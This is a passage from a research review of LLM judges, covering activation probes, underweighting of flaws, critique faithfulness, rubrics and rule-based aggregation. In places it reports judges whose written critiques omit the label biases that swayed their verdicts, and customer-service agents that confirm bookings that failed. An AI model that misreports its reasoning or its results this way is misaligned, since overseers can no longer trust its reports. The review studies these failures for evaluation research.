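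Much of the probe's accuracy came from answer length. On this benchmark, always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time, so a probe could do well by learning that rule. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%. A probe fitted to shuffled labels got 50.7%, so some information about quality remained.

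The table covers six of the eight benchmarks the researchers used for pairwise comparison. Its first column of figures shows how well length alone predicts the human label.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Judges' verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
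| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Where length was only weakly related to the right answer, the probe had almost no advantage over the verdicts. It had no advantage in two further tests where judges scored single answers against a rubric, although each test had only 80 human scores. These two results seem to conflict with the summary study, where judges also scored one text at a time. The tasks and the probes differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which result is more typical of single-answer scoring.

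A probe can recover information that the judge never used. In the late-train example, a judge's activations might record that the train arrives at 14:25 and, separately, that the traveller needs to be there by 14:00. A probe fitted to enough labelled examples could combine the two and flag the response, even if the judge never compared the times. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore distinguish three claims: that information is readable from the activations, that editing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. They found evidence for the first two and say that the third remains open.

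### Separating the judgment from the way it is expressed

A third study comes closer to showing that a judge can reach a conclusion and then fail to express it. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, kept the judged text fixed and changed only the instructions for answering. A model might have to say whether a proposed answer is correct, say whether it is *incorrect*, or answer "No" if it is correct and "Yes" if it isn't. None of these changes should affect the model's judgment of the answer.

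The method has three steps:

- Fit a simple probe on the ordinary question, "Is the proposed answer correct?" The probe amounts to a direction *w* in the space of activations.
- For each text, subtract the activations under one instruction from those under another. The text is the same, so the differences reflect the instruction. Across many texts they concentrate in a few directions, often about eight, which form the columns of a matrix *E*.
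- Remove those directions from the probe, which leaves (I − EEᵀ)w.

Jang and colleagues call the result the isolated judgment. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the question changed to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the model's own verdict scored 0.665 and the original probe scored 0.650. The isolated judgment scored 0.802, close to the 0.815 the original probe reached on the ordinary question. Results were similar for judging whether one statement follows from another and whether a response is safe.

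The researchers also fitted the probe to the model's own ordinary verdicts instead of the correct labels. In cases where the negated question made the model contradict itself, the isolated judgment still predicted the original verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. The model's internal judgment apparently stayed the same even though its stated verdict reversed.

This is good evidence that a model's internal judgment can fail to reach its written verdict, but the conditions were rather unusual. Few evaluation prompts ask a judge to say "No" when it means yes. Changing the answer format from yes or no to A or B, a more ordinary variation, made almost no difference to the probe. The verdicts were also single words or short sentences answering a yes-or-no question, with no critique.

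In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) compared two common answer formats, a 1-to-5 rating and a category such as yes or no. They traced which components affected the answer in five open models, and found a shared group active in both formats and separate groups nearer the output that each served only one. They then copied the shared group's activations from a prompt that led to a rating of 5 into a prompt that would otherwise have led to "No". If the shared group holds the judgment, the "No" should become a "Yes".

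In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed in at least 99% of cases on three of the five tasks. Other models were much less consistent. In Gemma 3 27B, the answer changed in 96.8% of cases when the task was to judge whether two sentences meant the same, but in 0.7% when it was to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the output stage, which they say works poorly when several labels compete. They concede that the shared group may depend on the format in those cases. The idea that a common judgment feeds separate output stages therefore fits Qwen2.5-7B well, but the other models only in part.

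### When the right answer hides bad reasoning

In other cases there seems to be no sound judgment to recover. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reasoning models on mathematics solutions that had the right final answer but faulty working. The solutions lacked an essential step, had their steps in random order, argued in a circle, or relied on a premise that the researchers had deleted from the question. The judge graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw.

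The models solved at least 94.7% of the problems themselves, but they were much worse at catching the flaws. OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2%, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, caught 83.4%. When the final answer was also wrong, every model caught at least 97.4%. A group of 195 people caught 74.5% on an easier selection of problems. Some of the failures are debatable, since people were close to chance at spotting missing steps, and a lenient teacher might give full marks for a correct solution that skips a step.

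Sun and colleagues had a language model sort the judges' written reasoning into types. In "blind endorsement", the judge misses the flaw. In "forced rationalisation", it notices something odd but invents a reason to accept it, which is closer to underweighting. Both types were common when the final answer was right, but forced rationalisation largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. Human annotators agreed with the sorting on only 74% of a sample of 100, so it was rough.

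One example concerns a collection of 60 toy vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that there are 20 trucks, without a derivation. GPT-6 Astra wrote that such principles justify nothing, but it still gave 3 out of 3, crediting the student with the equation t + 2t = 60, which the student had never written. The solution does say that 20 and its double make 60, so the equation has some basis in the text, though this is a generous reading.

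The researchers then fitted probes to activations from four open models, taken after the judge had read the solution but before it began to assess it. For GPT-oss-20B, they fitted a probe to sound solutions that the judge accepted and flawed ones that it rejected. The probe was right about 89% of the time on new cases of the same kinds, but less than 50% of the time on flawed solutions that the judge had accepted.

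That drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge's verdict was right in every case used to fit the probe. The probe could have learned to predict the verdict instead of the quality of the reasoning, and it would then fail wherever the verdict was wrong. A second probe, fitted to all three groups, is more informative, and it also stayed near chance on the flawed solutions that had fooled the judge. Information about the flaw might still exist in a form that a simple probe can't find, but the result is quite different from the one on LLMBar, where probes found a good deal of information that the verdicts did not reflect.

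Sun and colleagues tested the influence of the final answer by replacing the judge's activations at the answer with those from a copy of the solution in which the answer was one higher, such as 21 trucks instead of 20. The verdict flipped in 52% to 86% of the cases that had fooled the judge, depending on the model. The right answer evidently made the judge more likely to accept the bad reasoning. But the flips do not show that the judge had registered the flaw, because a solution with a wrong answer should be rejected anyway.

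Taken with the probe results, this suggests that a merit can stop the judge from detecting a flaw, as well as make up for one. In the weighted sum, the judge's score for the reasoning would already be too high, so changing the weights would not help much.

### Is the critique the real basis of the verdict?

The miss rate and the underweighting rate both rely on critiques, so it matters whether a critique gives the real reasons for a verdict. One test is to add something irrelevant that changes the verdict and see whether the critique mentions it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to questions and 100 pairs of short stories, with labels giving a supposed author or date.

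On the question-answering pairs, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. For Gemini, the figures were 58% and 42%. GPT-4o also chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was attributed to an expert and the other to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when those labels were swapped. In their critiques, the judges never gave a label as a reason and instead cited clarity, fluency and completeness.

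*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examines how labels affect a judge's written critique. Five small open judges compared pairs of summaries, which in most tests were paraphrases of the same content by the same model. The labels attributed each summary to a language model or an older kind of program, and could be true, false or meaningless. Even when a label left the verdict unchanged, the judges largely rewrote their critiques. For Mistral 7B, about 43% of these critiques leaned towards the label's description. For three of the other judges, the figure was 10% or less.

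It is uncertain how much the critiques changed. Tapwal and colleagues report a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between critiques, on a scale where 0 means identical. By their formula, the critiques would be nearly opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe of two short texts about the same summaries. In their tests of wordier or more confident summaries, the distance was 0.13 to 0.18 with the same basic prompt. They give no confidence intervals.

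In *The Silent Judge*, and in the basic prompt of Tapwal and colleagues, the judge had to state its verdict before its reasons, so the reasons could not have informed the verdict. This limits how far the results of both experiments apply to other judges.

Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, put the reasons first. Four judges checked whether AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions, answering yes or no to questions such as whether a text had at most 200 words. Each judge repeated every check up to 30 times in a batch, and 90 times in all. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average. The reasons varied far more. Shergadwala grouped the reasons that were essentially the same and measured the share of runs in the largest group:

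| What the judge had to check | Share of runs giving the most common reason |
|---|---|
| At most 200 words | 19% |
| Vision is "action-oriented" | 35% |
| Avoids corporate jargon | 76% |
| Names at least two project examples | 96% |

When a judge gives different reasons for the same verdict across runs, that doesn't show that it chose the verdict first. A judge that counts 185 words in a text in one run and 192 in another has miscounted at least once, but both counts support the verdict that the text is short enough. A judge might also support its verdict that a statement is action-oriented by quoting "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next, and both quotations could be fair. The varying word counts do show that the stated number is unreliable evidence of how the judge reached its verdict.

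### Three explanations of underweighting

Suppose a judge names a serious error and still gives a high score. It may have weighed the error and let other merits outvote it. It may have settled on the score first and written the critique around it. Or it may have reached a sound judgment and lost it when converting it to a number. These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What the critique should look like | What should correct the verdict |
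|---|---|---|
| Outvoted | Names the flaw, then dwells on merits | Removing the merits that compete with it |
| Verdict first | Omits the flaw or explains it away | Making the judge set out its evidence before deciding |
| Lost in conversion | Describes the flaw accurately and treats it as serious | Changing the scale or format, or reading the judgment from the activations |

None of the activation studies picked out cases in which a critique named a flaw and the verdict ignored it, and most had no critiques at all. They can show that a given kind of loss is possible, but not how often it causes underweighting. *Cherry-pick Override* looks at judges' own errors. It reports that two fact-checking judges, when asked afresh, recognised the conflict in the evidence for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly given a one-sided verdict. They reported a conflict for under 12% of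 the claims where a one-sided verdict was right, so they were not reporting conflict regardless of the evidence. The judges were therefore probably able to see the conflict in most of the claims they got wrong, but this result fits all three explanations.

The best evidence that judges notice flaws but let other qualities outweigh them comes from the implicit weights described earlier and from the long answers that GPT-4 preferred after noticing their errors. One result from Mukherjee and Sitaram counts against a simple version of this explanation. They found the direction in the activations that carried the preference for longer answers, and removing it eliminated that preference. If length had merely been outweighing a sound judgment, the verdicts should then have agreed better with people's, but agreement did not change. Other surface qualities may have outweighed the sound judgment instead,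 or it may never have contributed to the verdict.

*The Silent Judge* supports the idea that the verdict comes first, at least when the prompt demands it first. A test by Tapwal and colleagues also supports this idea. They showed judges false labels and then revealed the true ones. With the basic prompt, the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. When they had to record quotations as evidence and score only from those, they changed 5% to 22%. But that prompt also produced far more ties, which may explain part of the stability.

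Two findings fit this explanation badly. First, Sun and colleagues tracked their probe while GPT-oss-20B reasoned about the flawed solutions that fooled it. The estimated chance that the model regarded a solution as valid began near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict, so the judge seems to have come to accept the solution while reasoning, instead of defending an early decision. Second, a critique written to justify a high score need not mention a serious fault, yet Gemini 3 Pro called the trigonometry student's mistake a "Major Error", and the auditor of research packages labelled contradictions critical before giving middling or good scores.

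Those two cases look more like a failure in conversion, or a judge applying a more forgiving rule than its rubric. There is plenty of evidence that conversion is unreliable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate the same response ten times and found that at least 20% of ratings differed from the most common one. On a 1-to-5 scale, Llama 70B rated the preferred response in a pair strictly higher only 50.1% of the time. *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes contradictions between a judge's scores and its pairwise choices partly to the information lost in whole-number scores.

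Just before it answers, a judge assigns a probability to each possible score. Suppose it puts 90% on a 4 and 10% on a 5 for a sound response, an average of 4.1, and 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3 for a flawed copy, an average of 3.6. The flaw lowers the average by half a point, but if the judge outputs its most likely score, both responses get a 4. *TrustJudge* uses the probabilities instead of the single score, which reduced the contradictions without making the judge less accurate.

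This kind of rounding can hide a small penalty but not a large one, so it cannot explain why the auditor of research packages gave a 3 or a 4 where the rubric called for a 1.

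## Do rubrics and criterion-by-criterion judging help?

A rubric should reduce underweighting, because it tells the judge which faults matter. But there are three ways to use one, and they work differently. Take a rubric with ten criteria:

| Design | Calls to the judge | What the judge returns | What combines the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric with an overall verdict | 1 | 1 verdict | The judge |
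| Whole-rubric judging | 1 | 10 verdicts | A formula |
| Per-criterion judging | 10 | 10 verdicts | A formula |

When a judge gives an overall verdict, it still decides how much each flaw counts, so it can name a flaw and then discount it. General-purpose rubrics used this way did not help GPT-4-Turbo in FBI or the newer judges that scored single answers in FOCUS, and Gemini 3 Pro gave some students far too many points despite a detailed marking scheme. In the other two designs, the judge does not do the final weighing, so it can underweight a flaw only within a criterion, by describing a shortfall and still marking the criterion as met.

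### The halo effect

The usual reason for scoring each criterion in a separate call is to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others. Psychologists described it in human raters as early as 1920. In the late-train example, a judge that has just praised the layout and the luggage advice may judge the arrival time less harshly.

A language model could be prone to this because it writes its output in order, and each new word depends on the words before it. Let x be the question, o the response, cₖ a criterion and zₖ the verdict on it. The two designs then draw the verdict from different distributions:

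- Whole-rubric: zₖ ~ p(z | x, o, c₁, …, c_K, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁)
- Per-criterion: zₖ ~ p(z | x, o, cₖ)

Judging each criterion in a separate call keeps the judge from seeing the other criteria, the earlier verdicts, and any critiques attached to those verdicts. The judge still sees the response itself, so polished writing can influence every verdict.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example simplified from a real case. A coding assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused but cited the rule. The judge's only criterion was whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered yes because the assistant had refused to reveal secrets. That refusal was correct but irrelevant to the criterion.

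### One call or many

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested both whole-rubric and per-criterion judging on the same material. Three inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two decision models (Jev and the Decider) assessed 5,003 text-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human labels. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no critique.

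Whether the LLM judges took one criterion at a time or read the whole rubric made little difference to how they compared with the decision models. On HealthBench, a set of chatbot replies to health questions, the LLM judges' verdicts from separate calls matched the human labels 70.4% of the time for Luna, 76.4% for DeepSeek and 79.6% for Gemini, compared with 77.1% for Jev. Across all the test sets, Jev's accuracy differed significantly from an LLM judge's in 8 of 27 comparisons when the LLM judges took one criterion at a time, and in 7 of 27 when they read the whole rubric. Jev was significantly ahead in four comparisons each time. Its verdicts were the same in both sets of comparisons, so a large fall in the LLM judges' accuracy should have put it ahead more often. Whole-rubric judging also cost about 45% less for Luna and Gemini.

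If verdicts strongly influenced each other, whole-rubric judging should have been clearly less accurate. But accuracy against human labels is an indirect test, because people are subject to the halo effect too. In one of the benchmarks, human ratings of correctness and overall helpfulness correlated at 0.94, so a judge with the same tendency would look accurate there.

Most of these texts were short, and in seven of the nine test sets none exceeded 1,114 words. Peng and colleagues used much longer texts in their benchmark, RuVerBench, which has 2,458 items, each with one criterion and a human label. The texts are research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens and records of coding agents at work averaging about 49,400. On a fifth of the benchmark, Peng and colleagues varied the number of criteria per call. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria marked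 as met and the share of unmet criteria marked as unmet. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points, compared with one criterion per call for five of the six judges tested.

| Judge | Research: 2 per call | Research: 3 | Research: 4 | Coding: 2 per call | Coding: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −31.6 |
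| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −5.4 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −4.9 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −25.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −3.7 | −3.6 | −1.5 | −9.5 | −21.7 |

Batching hurt performance only slightly on the research reports but a great deal on the coding records. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge having to make several decisions from tool calls, edits and failed attempts scattered through a very long record.

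The coding losses are so large that they may have another cause as well. GLM-5.1 scored 80.8 on the full coding benchmark with one criterion per call, so losing 35 points would leave it at about chance. An extreme halo effect could produce such a result, since a judge that marked every criterion as met would score 50. Peng and colleagues assigned a random label to any verdict their software could not read, so badly formatted output could also produce it. The figures are also imprecise, because only 145 of the 843 coding criteria were unmet. A fifth of the benchmark would contain about 29 of them, and those 29 determine half of the score.

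Judging all the criteria in one call also makes weak judges less accurate. In the training study by Zhang and colleagues, it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The very small judge Qwen2.5-3B became more lenient at every position in the rubric, whereas the larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. The added leniency looks like a halo effect, but it was smallest near the end of the list. That doesn't fit a halo effect that builds up from verdict to verdict, because praise for early criteria should then have raised the later verdicts most.

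Separate calls therefore seem worth the money when the text is very long or the judge is weak. There is little evidence that they work by limiting the halo effect. None of these three studies tested for that effect directly, for example by planting an error that affects one criterion and checking whether the verdicts on the other criteria change.

### How reliable is a verdict on one criterion?

With one criterion per call, the best judges on RuVerBench did about as well as people. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7 and human annotators averaged 94.5. On coding records, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 and the annotators averaged 90.5. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because they worked in two independent groups and the final labels came from settling disagreements between the two.

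Rubrics in everyday use may be harder to apply than those of Peng and colleagues, who removed criteria that were ambiguous, called for subjective preferences or combined several independent conditions.

They found two common kinds of error. In "partial satisfaction", the judge accepts fragments of evidence as if they met the whole criterion. One criterion required a coding agent to merge its similar tests into shared ones. GPT-5.4 ignored the remaining repetitive tests and marked the criterion as met because the agent had merged some. In "requirement expansion", the judge adds a demand that is not in the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right GitHub filters because the answer did not explicitly call them a necessary safeguard.

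Judges can also differ in leniency even when they judge one criterion at a time. *Autorubric* (2026) compared 2,793 pairs of verdicts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on single criteria for research reports. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of the pairs. In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude marked it as unmet.

Consulting several judges would help most if they made different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's 84 most confident wrong answers on graded scales with the three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. When the LLM judges read the whole rubric at once, 96.8% of their verdicts repeated it. For the Decider's most confident errors, the rate was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

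Some of these may not be errors. Jev made 72 of the 84 on items with several human raters, and the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of those 72.

The best judges on RuVerBench also shared more errors than chance would predict, if "overlap" means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records, while independent judges with the same error rates would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. These judges seem much less alike than those in Rao and Callison-Burch, but the RuVerBench figures cover all errors, while Rao and Callison-Burch selected the ones that Jev was surest about.

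Shared errors limit what a panel of judges can achieve. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the median verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Asking the same judge repeatedly has a similar limit. On about a fifth of the RuVerBench coding criteria, GPT-OSS-120B gave the wrong verdict in most of nine runs, so a majority vote would not correct the error.

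### Does the critique support the verdict on a single criterion?

When a judge considers one criterion at a time, merits under other criteria should no longer outweigh a flaw. If judges underweight flaws only because of those other merits, their verdicts should then match their critiques.

Zhang and colleagues used a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check whether a judge's critique supported its verdict. The model was given the response, the criterion, the critique and the verdict. A "true" verdict counted as supported only if the critique supported every required part of the criterion, and a "false" verdict only if, according to the critique, at least one part was missing, contradicted or insufficient. When the judge gave a score from 0 to 10 instead, the score had to reasonably reflect how far the response met the criterion according to the critique, with some allowance for small differences.

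True/false verdicts matched their critiques more often than numeric scores did in seven of the eight settings, which combined two judges, two models under training and two subjects. The true/false verdicts were not fully consistent either, since how well they matched the critiques depended on whether the critique or the verdict came first. The gap between critique and verdict therefore remains even when the judge assesses a single criterion, though it is usually smaller when the judge only has to answer true or false.

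Not every mismatch is a case of underweighting. The check failed critiques that were too vague to support any verdict, and it counted overly harsh verdicts as well as overly generous ones. A score from 0 to 10 can also be wrong in more ways than a true/false answer. Both judges were small models by current standards, so stronger ones may be more consistent.

Numeric scores matched the critiques less well than true/false verdicts did, but models trained on numeric scores did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. This is probably because numeric scores can separate responses that true/false verdicts leave tied, and a group of responses that all receive the same reward provides no training signal.

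### Rubrics learned from known outcomes

A rubric with a single overall verdict may work better if its wording comes from cases with known outcomes. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, using AI agents that handled simulated customer-service requests. A program could check whether each agent had left the company's database in the correct state.

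RubricForge has a judge assess past runs with a draft rubric and compares its verdicts with the known outcomes. A language model then revises the rubric's wording based on the judge's mistakes. RubricForge keeps the version whose verdicts best match the outcomes of a separate set of runs and uses it unchanged on new ones. The judge reads each new run once, without access to the database, and returns a pass or fail, a score and a one-sentence reason.

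Quinn and colleagues were mainly concerned about agents that sound successful when they have failed. An agent might verify the customer's identity, explain its plan and confirm a booking that didn't go through. The false-pass rate, the share of failed runs that the judge passed, was 11.5% with the induced rubric and 17.3% for an ordinary judge with a generic rubric.

Quinn and colleagues describe this as a reduction of roughly half, but it is a reduction of a third and rests on three runs. The rates are consistent with 52 failed runs, of which the ordinary judge passed nine and the judge with the induced rubric passed six. The ordinary judge was never right on a run where the other was wrong, which is encouraging because it means the induced rubric did not gain its advantage by failing good runs. But a difference of three runs to none could easily be chance (p = 0.248). Quinn and colleagues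 apply that test to overall agreement and treat the lower false-pass rate as the main gain, but both differences come from the same three runs.

On a second task, online shopping, the induced rubric ranked runs slightly better than the ordinary judge did (a correlation of 0.410 with the true outcomes, against 0.370), but the ordinary judge's scores were slightly closer to the true values. These results make induced rubrics worth testing on a larger scale, but they cannot show whether the judge noticed more failures or gave more weight to those it noticed.

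### Stricter is not the same as better weighed

A detailed prompt can also reduce false passes just by making the judge stricter. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models judged 600 answers to very hard questions. The judges saw the correct answer and had to say whether the proposed one was right. The shortest prompt contained only a minimal instruction, while the longest added detailed rules, a reasoning procedure and more examples.

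False passes made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with the short prompt and 52.4% with the long prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff call this share the leniency rate. Accuracy barely changed, and averaged 96.5% across all the designs.

A judge with that accuracy makes 21 errors on 600 answers. At the two leniency rates, they would divide like this:

| Prompt | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Total errors |
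|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 17 | 4 | 21 |
| Long | 11 | 10 | 21 |

The long prompt prevents about six false passes but causes about six false failures, so the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The prompt may still be worth using if passing a wrong answer is the worse mistake.

The accuracy figure is somewhat inflated. Where at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth, so any error that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct.

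Better weighing would change how responses compare with each other. In the earlier example, where accuracy had a weight of only 0.2, the response with the wrong train scored 7.6 and the one with the right train scored 6.4. A stricter judge might take 2 points off both, leaving 5.6 and 4.4. With a pass mark of 6, both responses would now fail, and the one with the wrong train would still rank higher. Raising the weight on accuracy to 0.6 reverses the order.

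Whether strictness helps depends on how lenient the judge already is. Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that told judges to accept a criterion only when the response met it explicitly and completely. On coding records, the prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Some judges are already too harsh. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, all three LLM judges gave lower average ratings than people did on six of the seven test sets with graded scales. People put 36.3% of their ratings for learners' essays in the top two levels, but no LLM judge put more than 4.2% there.

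### Unlisted flaws and criteria that interfere

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on rubrics and reports objections to the whole approach. One is that a rubric directs the judge's attention to what it lists and so permits the judge to ignore everything else. If the rubric for the late-train response covered the fare, the platform and the clarity of the advice, but not the arrival time, the response would meet every criterion. A judge that gives an overall verdict could still penalise the late arrival, but a judge that checks one criterion at a time would have nowhere to record it. Per-criterion judging therefore depends more on having a complete rubric.

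Language models often write the rubrics. According to the survey, these rubrics tend to cover surface features such as format and length and to neglect important matters such as safety and whether a task is feasible. In RubricBench, a test with 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The survey also cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. These results show that the quality of the rubric matters a great deal and that a poor one can be worse than none, but they do not show that good rubrics make judges overlook unlisted flaws.

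Rubric-based scoring did much worse than pairwise comparison on legal work, where much of what makes the work good may be hard to list. The survey reports that in JudgmentBench, rubric-based scores had a correlation of only 0.150 with the correct quality ranking, compared with 0.908 for pairwise comparison. This does not isolate the effect of the rubric, because the two methods also differ in whether the judge scores items separately or compares them, and comparison can reveal small differences that separate scores hide.

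The other objection is that criteria interfere with one another. Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that each added criterion creates more ways for one judgment to affect another. They also report that rubrics improve accuracy on ordinary samples but reduce it on adversarial ones, which are designed to mislead the judge. Judging each criterion in a separate call removes the most direct source of interference, because the judge no longer sees its other verdicts.

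But some criteria ought to affect each other. Giving the correct platform is useful only if the response recommends the right train, yet a judge that checks the platform separately will award credit for it even when the train is wrong. The survey cites work on a method called GEAR, which found that adding up criteria as if they were independent produces this kind of false credit. Separate calls cannot solve the problem because no single call covers both criteria, so the formula that combines the verdicts has to account for the dependency.

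## Computing the verdict from the listed flaws

A developer can stop a judge from discounting the flaws it names by having it report only its findings, or a score for each criterion, and computing the verdict from them with a fixed rule. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this explicit aggregation, and calls it implicit aggregation when the judge combines the findings itself. Developers use both. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), for example, two judges aggregate implicitly, each reading the whole rubric and giving a single rating from 1 to 5. Translation researchers aggregate explicitly when they compute MQM scores by formula, and the researchers who tested the auditor of research packages proposed a fixed rule for its scores.

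One reason to use a rule is that LLM judges make arithmetic mistakes. In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025) had judges mark answers from the Brazilian bar exam item by item and add up the points. On one essay, GPT-4o reported a total of 4.60 when its item scores summed to 4.80. On a short question in the same exam, worth at most 1.25 points, it gave 2.00, which brought the exam total to 10.35 out of 10. A few lines of code would catch both errors, but Pires and colleagues note that their pipeline did not automatically check sums or permitted ranges.

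Slips of this size matter less than the judge's freedom to decide how much a flaw counts. A rule would have stopped the auditor of research packages from giving a 3 or a 4 after it found a critical contradiction. But it would not have corrected Gemini 3 Pro's mark for the student's incomplete proof, because the mistake was in the severity rating, not the addition. A rule controls only how the ratings are combined and how the final verdict is stated. The judge still has to detect the flaw and rate its severity.

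### One pair of responses under three rules

In this invented example, a judge has scored two responses from 1 to 5 on three criteria. Three rules then combine the same scores.

| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Style | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | Gate: accuracy of at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.67 | 4.2 | Passes |
| B | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.2 | Barred |

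B, the inaccurate response, wins under equal weights, but A wins under the other two rules. If completeness and style share the remaining weight equally, A wins whenever the weight on accuracy is more than 0.4.

The weights and the gate give the same verdict on this pair, but they can give different verdicts on others. Suppose a mediocre response C scores 3 on everything. With a weight of 0.6 on accuracy, B beats C by 3.2 to 3.0, because its completeness and style make up for its errors. Under the gate, B loses to C however high its other scores are.

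A fixed rule can therefore underweight errors, just as a judge can. With equal weights, it does so every time a response like B is compared with one like A. The rule's advantage is that anyone can read and change it.

### Where the weights come from

One option is to ask the model for weights. *DnA-Eval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the judge scores two responses on several qualities, each in a separate query. The judge also proposes a percentage weight for each quality, and a program adds up the weighted scores. The judge sees only the question when it proposes the weights, so it cannot choose them to favor one of the responses.

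Li and colleagues also ran the most direct test of computed verdicts. They gave the judge its own scores for each quality, had it write the overall scores itself, and compared these with a calculated sum. Across four models and four benchmarks, the sum agreed with human preferences more often than the judge's overall scores did in 14 of 16 comparisons, equally often in one and less often in one.

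The calculation helped the weakest judges most, adding an average of about 8 percentage points across the four benchmarks for Mistral 7B but only about 1 for GPT-4. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, GPT-4 agreed with people on 70.8% of pairs when it scored the responses directly, 75.5% when it combined its own scores for each quality, and 77.1% when the program combined them. Most of that improvement came from judging the qualities separately. The models all date from 2023, and newer judges may gain even less.

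The researchers attribute the difference to the models' trouble with arithmetic. But they describe giving the judge the scores but not the weights, so it may have added correctly using different weights.

All four models sensibly proposed giving accuracy more weight and creativity less for mathematics than for writing. But on MT-Bench and LLMBar, the models' rankings of the qualities generally differed more from people's rankings than people's rankings differed from each other.

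Another option is to fit the rule to human scores. In *HD-EVAL*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 break a task into criteria and sub-criteria and score each text on all of them. They trained a small model to predict human scores from GPT-4's scores and tested it on held-out texts. The table shows correlations with the human scores.

| Type of text | GPT-4's own score | Plain average of criteria | Fitted rule |
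|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.538 | 0.555 | 0.617 |
| Conversations | 0.567 | 0.600 | 0.616 |
| Text generated from data | 0.436 | 0.406 | 0.510 |

The last two columns use the same criteria, so the difference between them comes from how the rule combines the scores. Fitting helped every time, although only slightly for conversations. The plain average was a little better than GPT-4's own score for two types of text and worse for the third, which suggests that combining the scores outside the judge helps little if the weights are poor. However, GPT-4 gave its own score without the detailed criteria, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of aggregation.

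Fitting has drawbacks. The rule in the table is a small neural network, which is harder to read than a list of weights. A simple linear formula, fitted with half as much human data, reached only 0.495 on conversations, below GPT-4's own score. Fitted weights also reflect the preferences of the people who supplied the scores, so a rule fitted to the scores of Wu and Aji's crowd workers would favour long answers with major errors.

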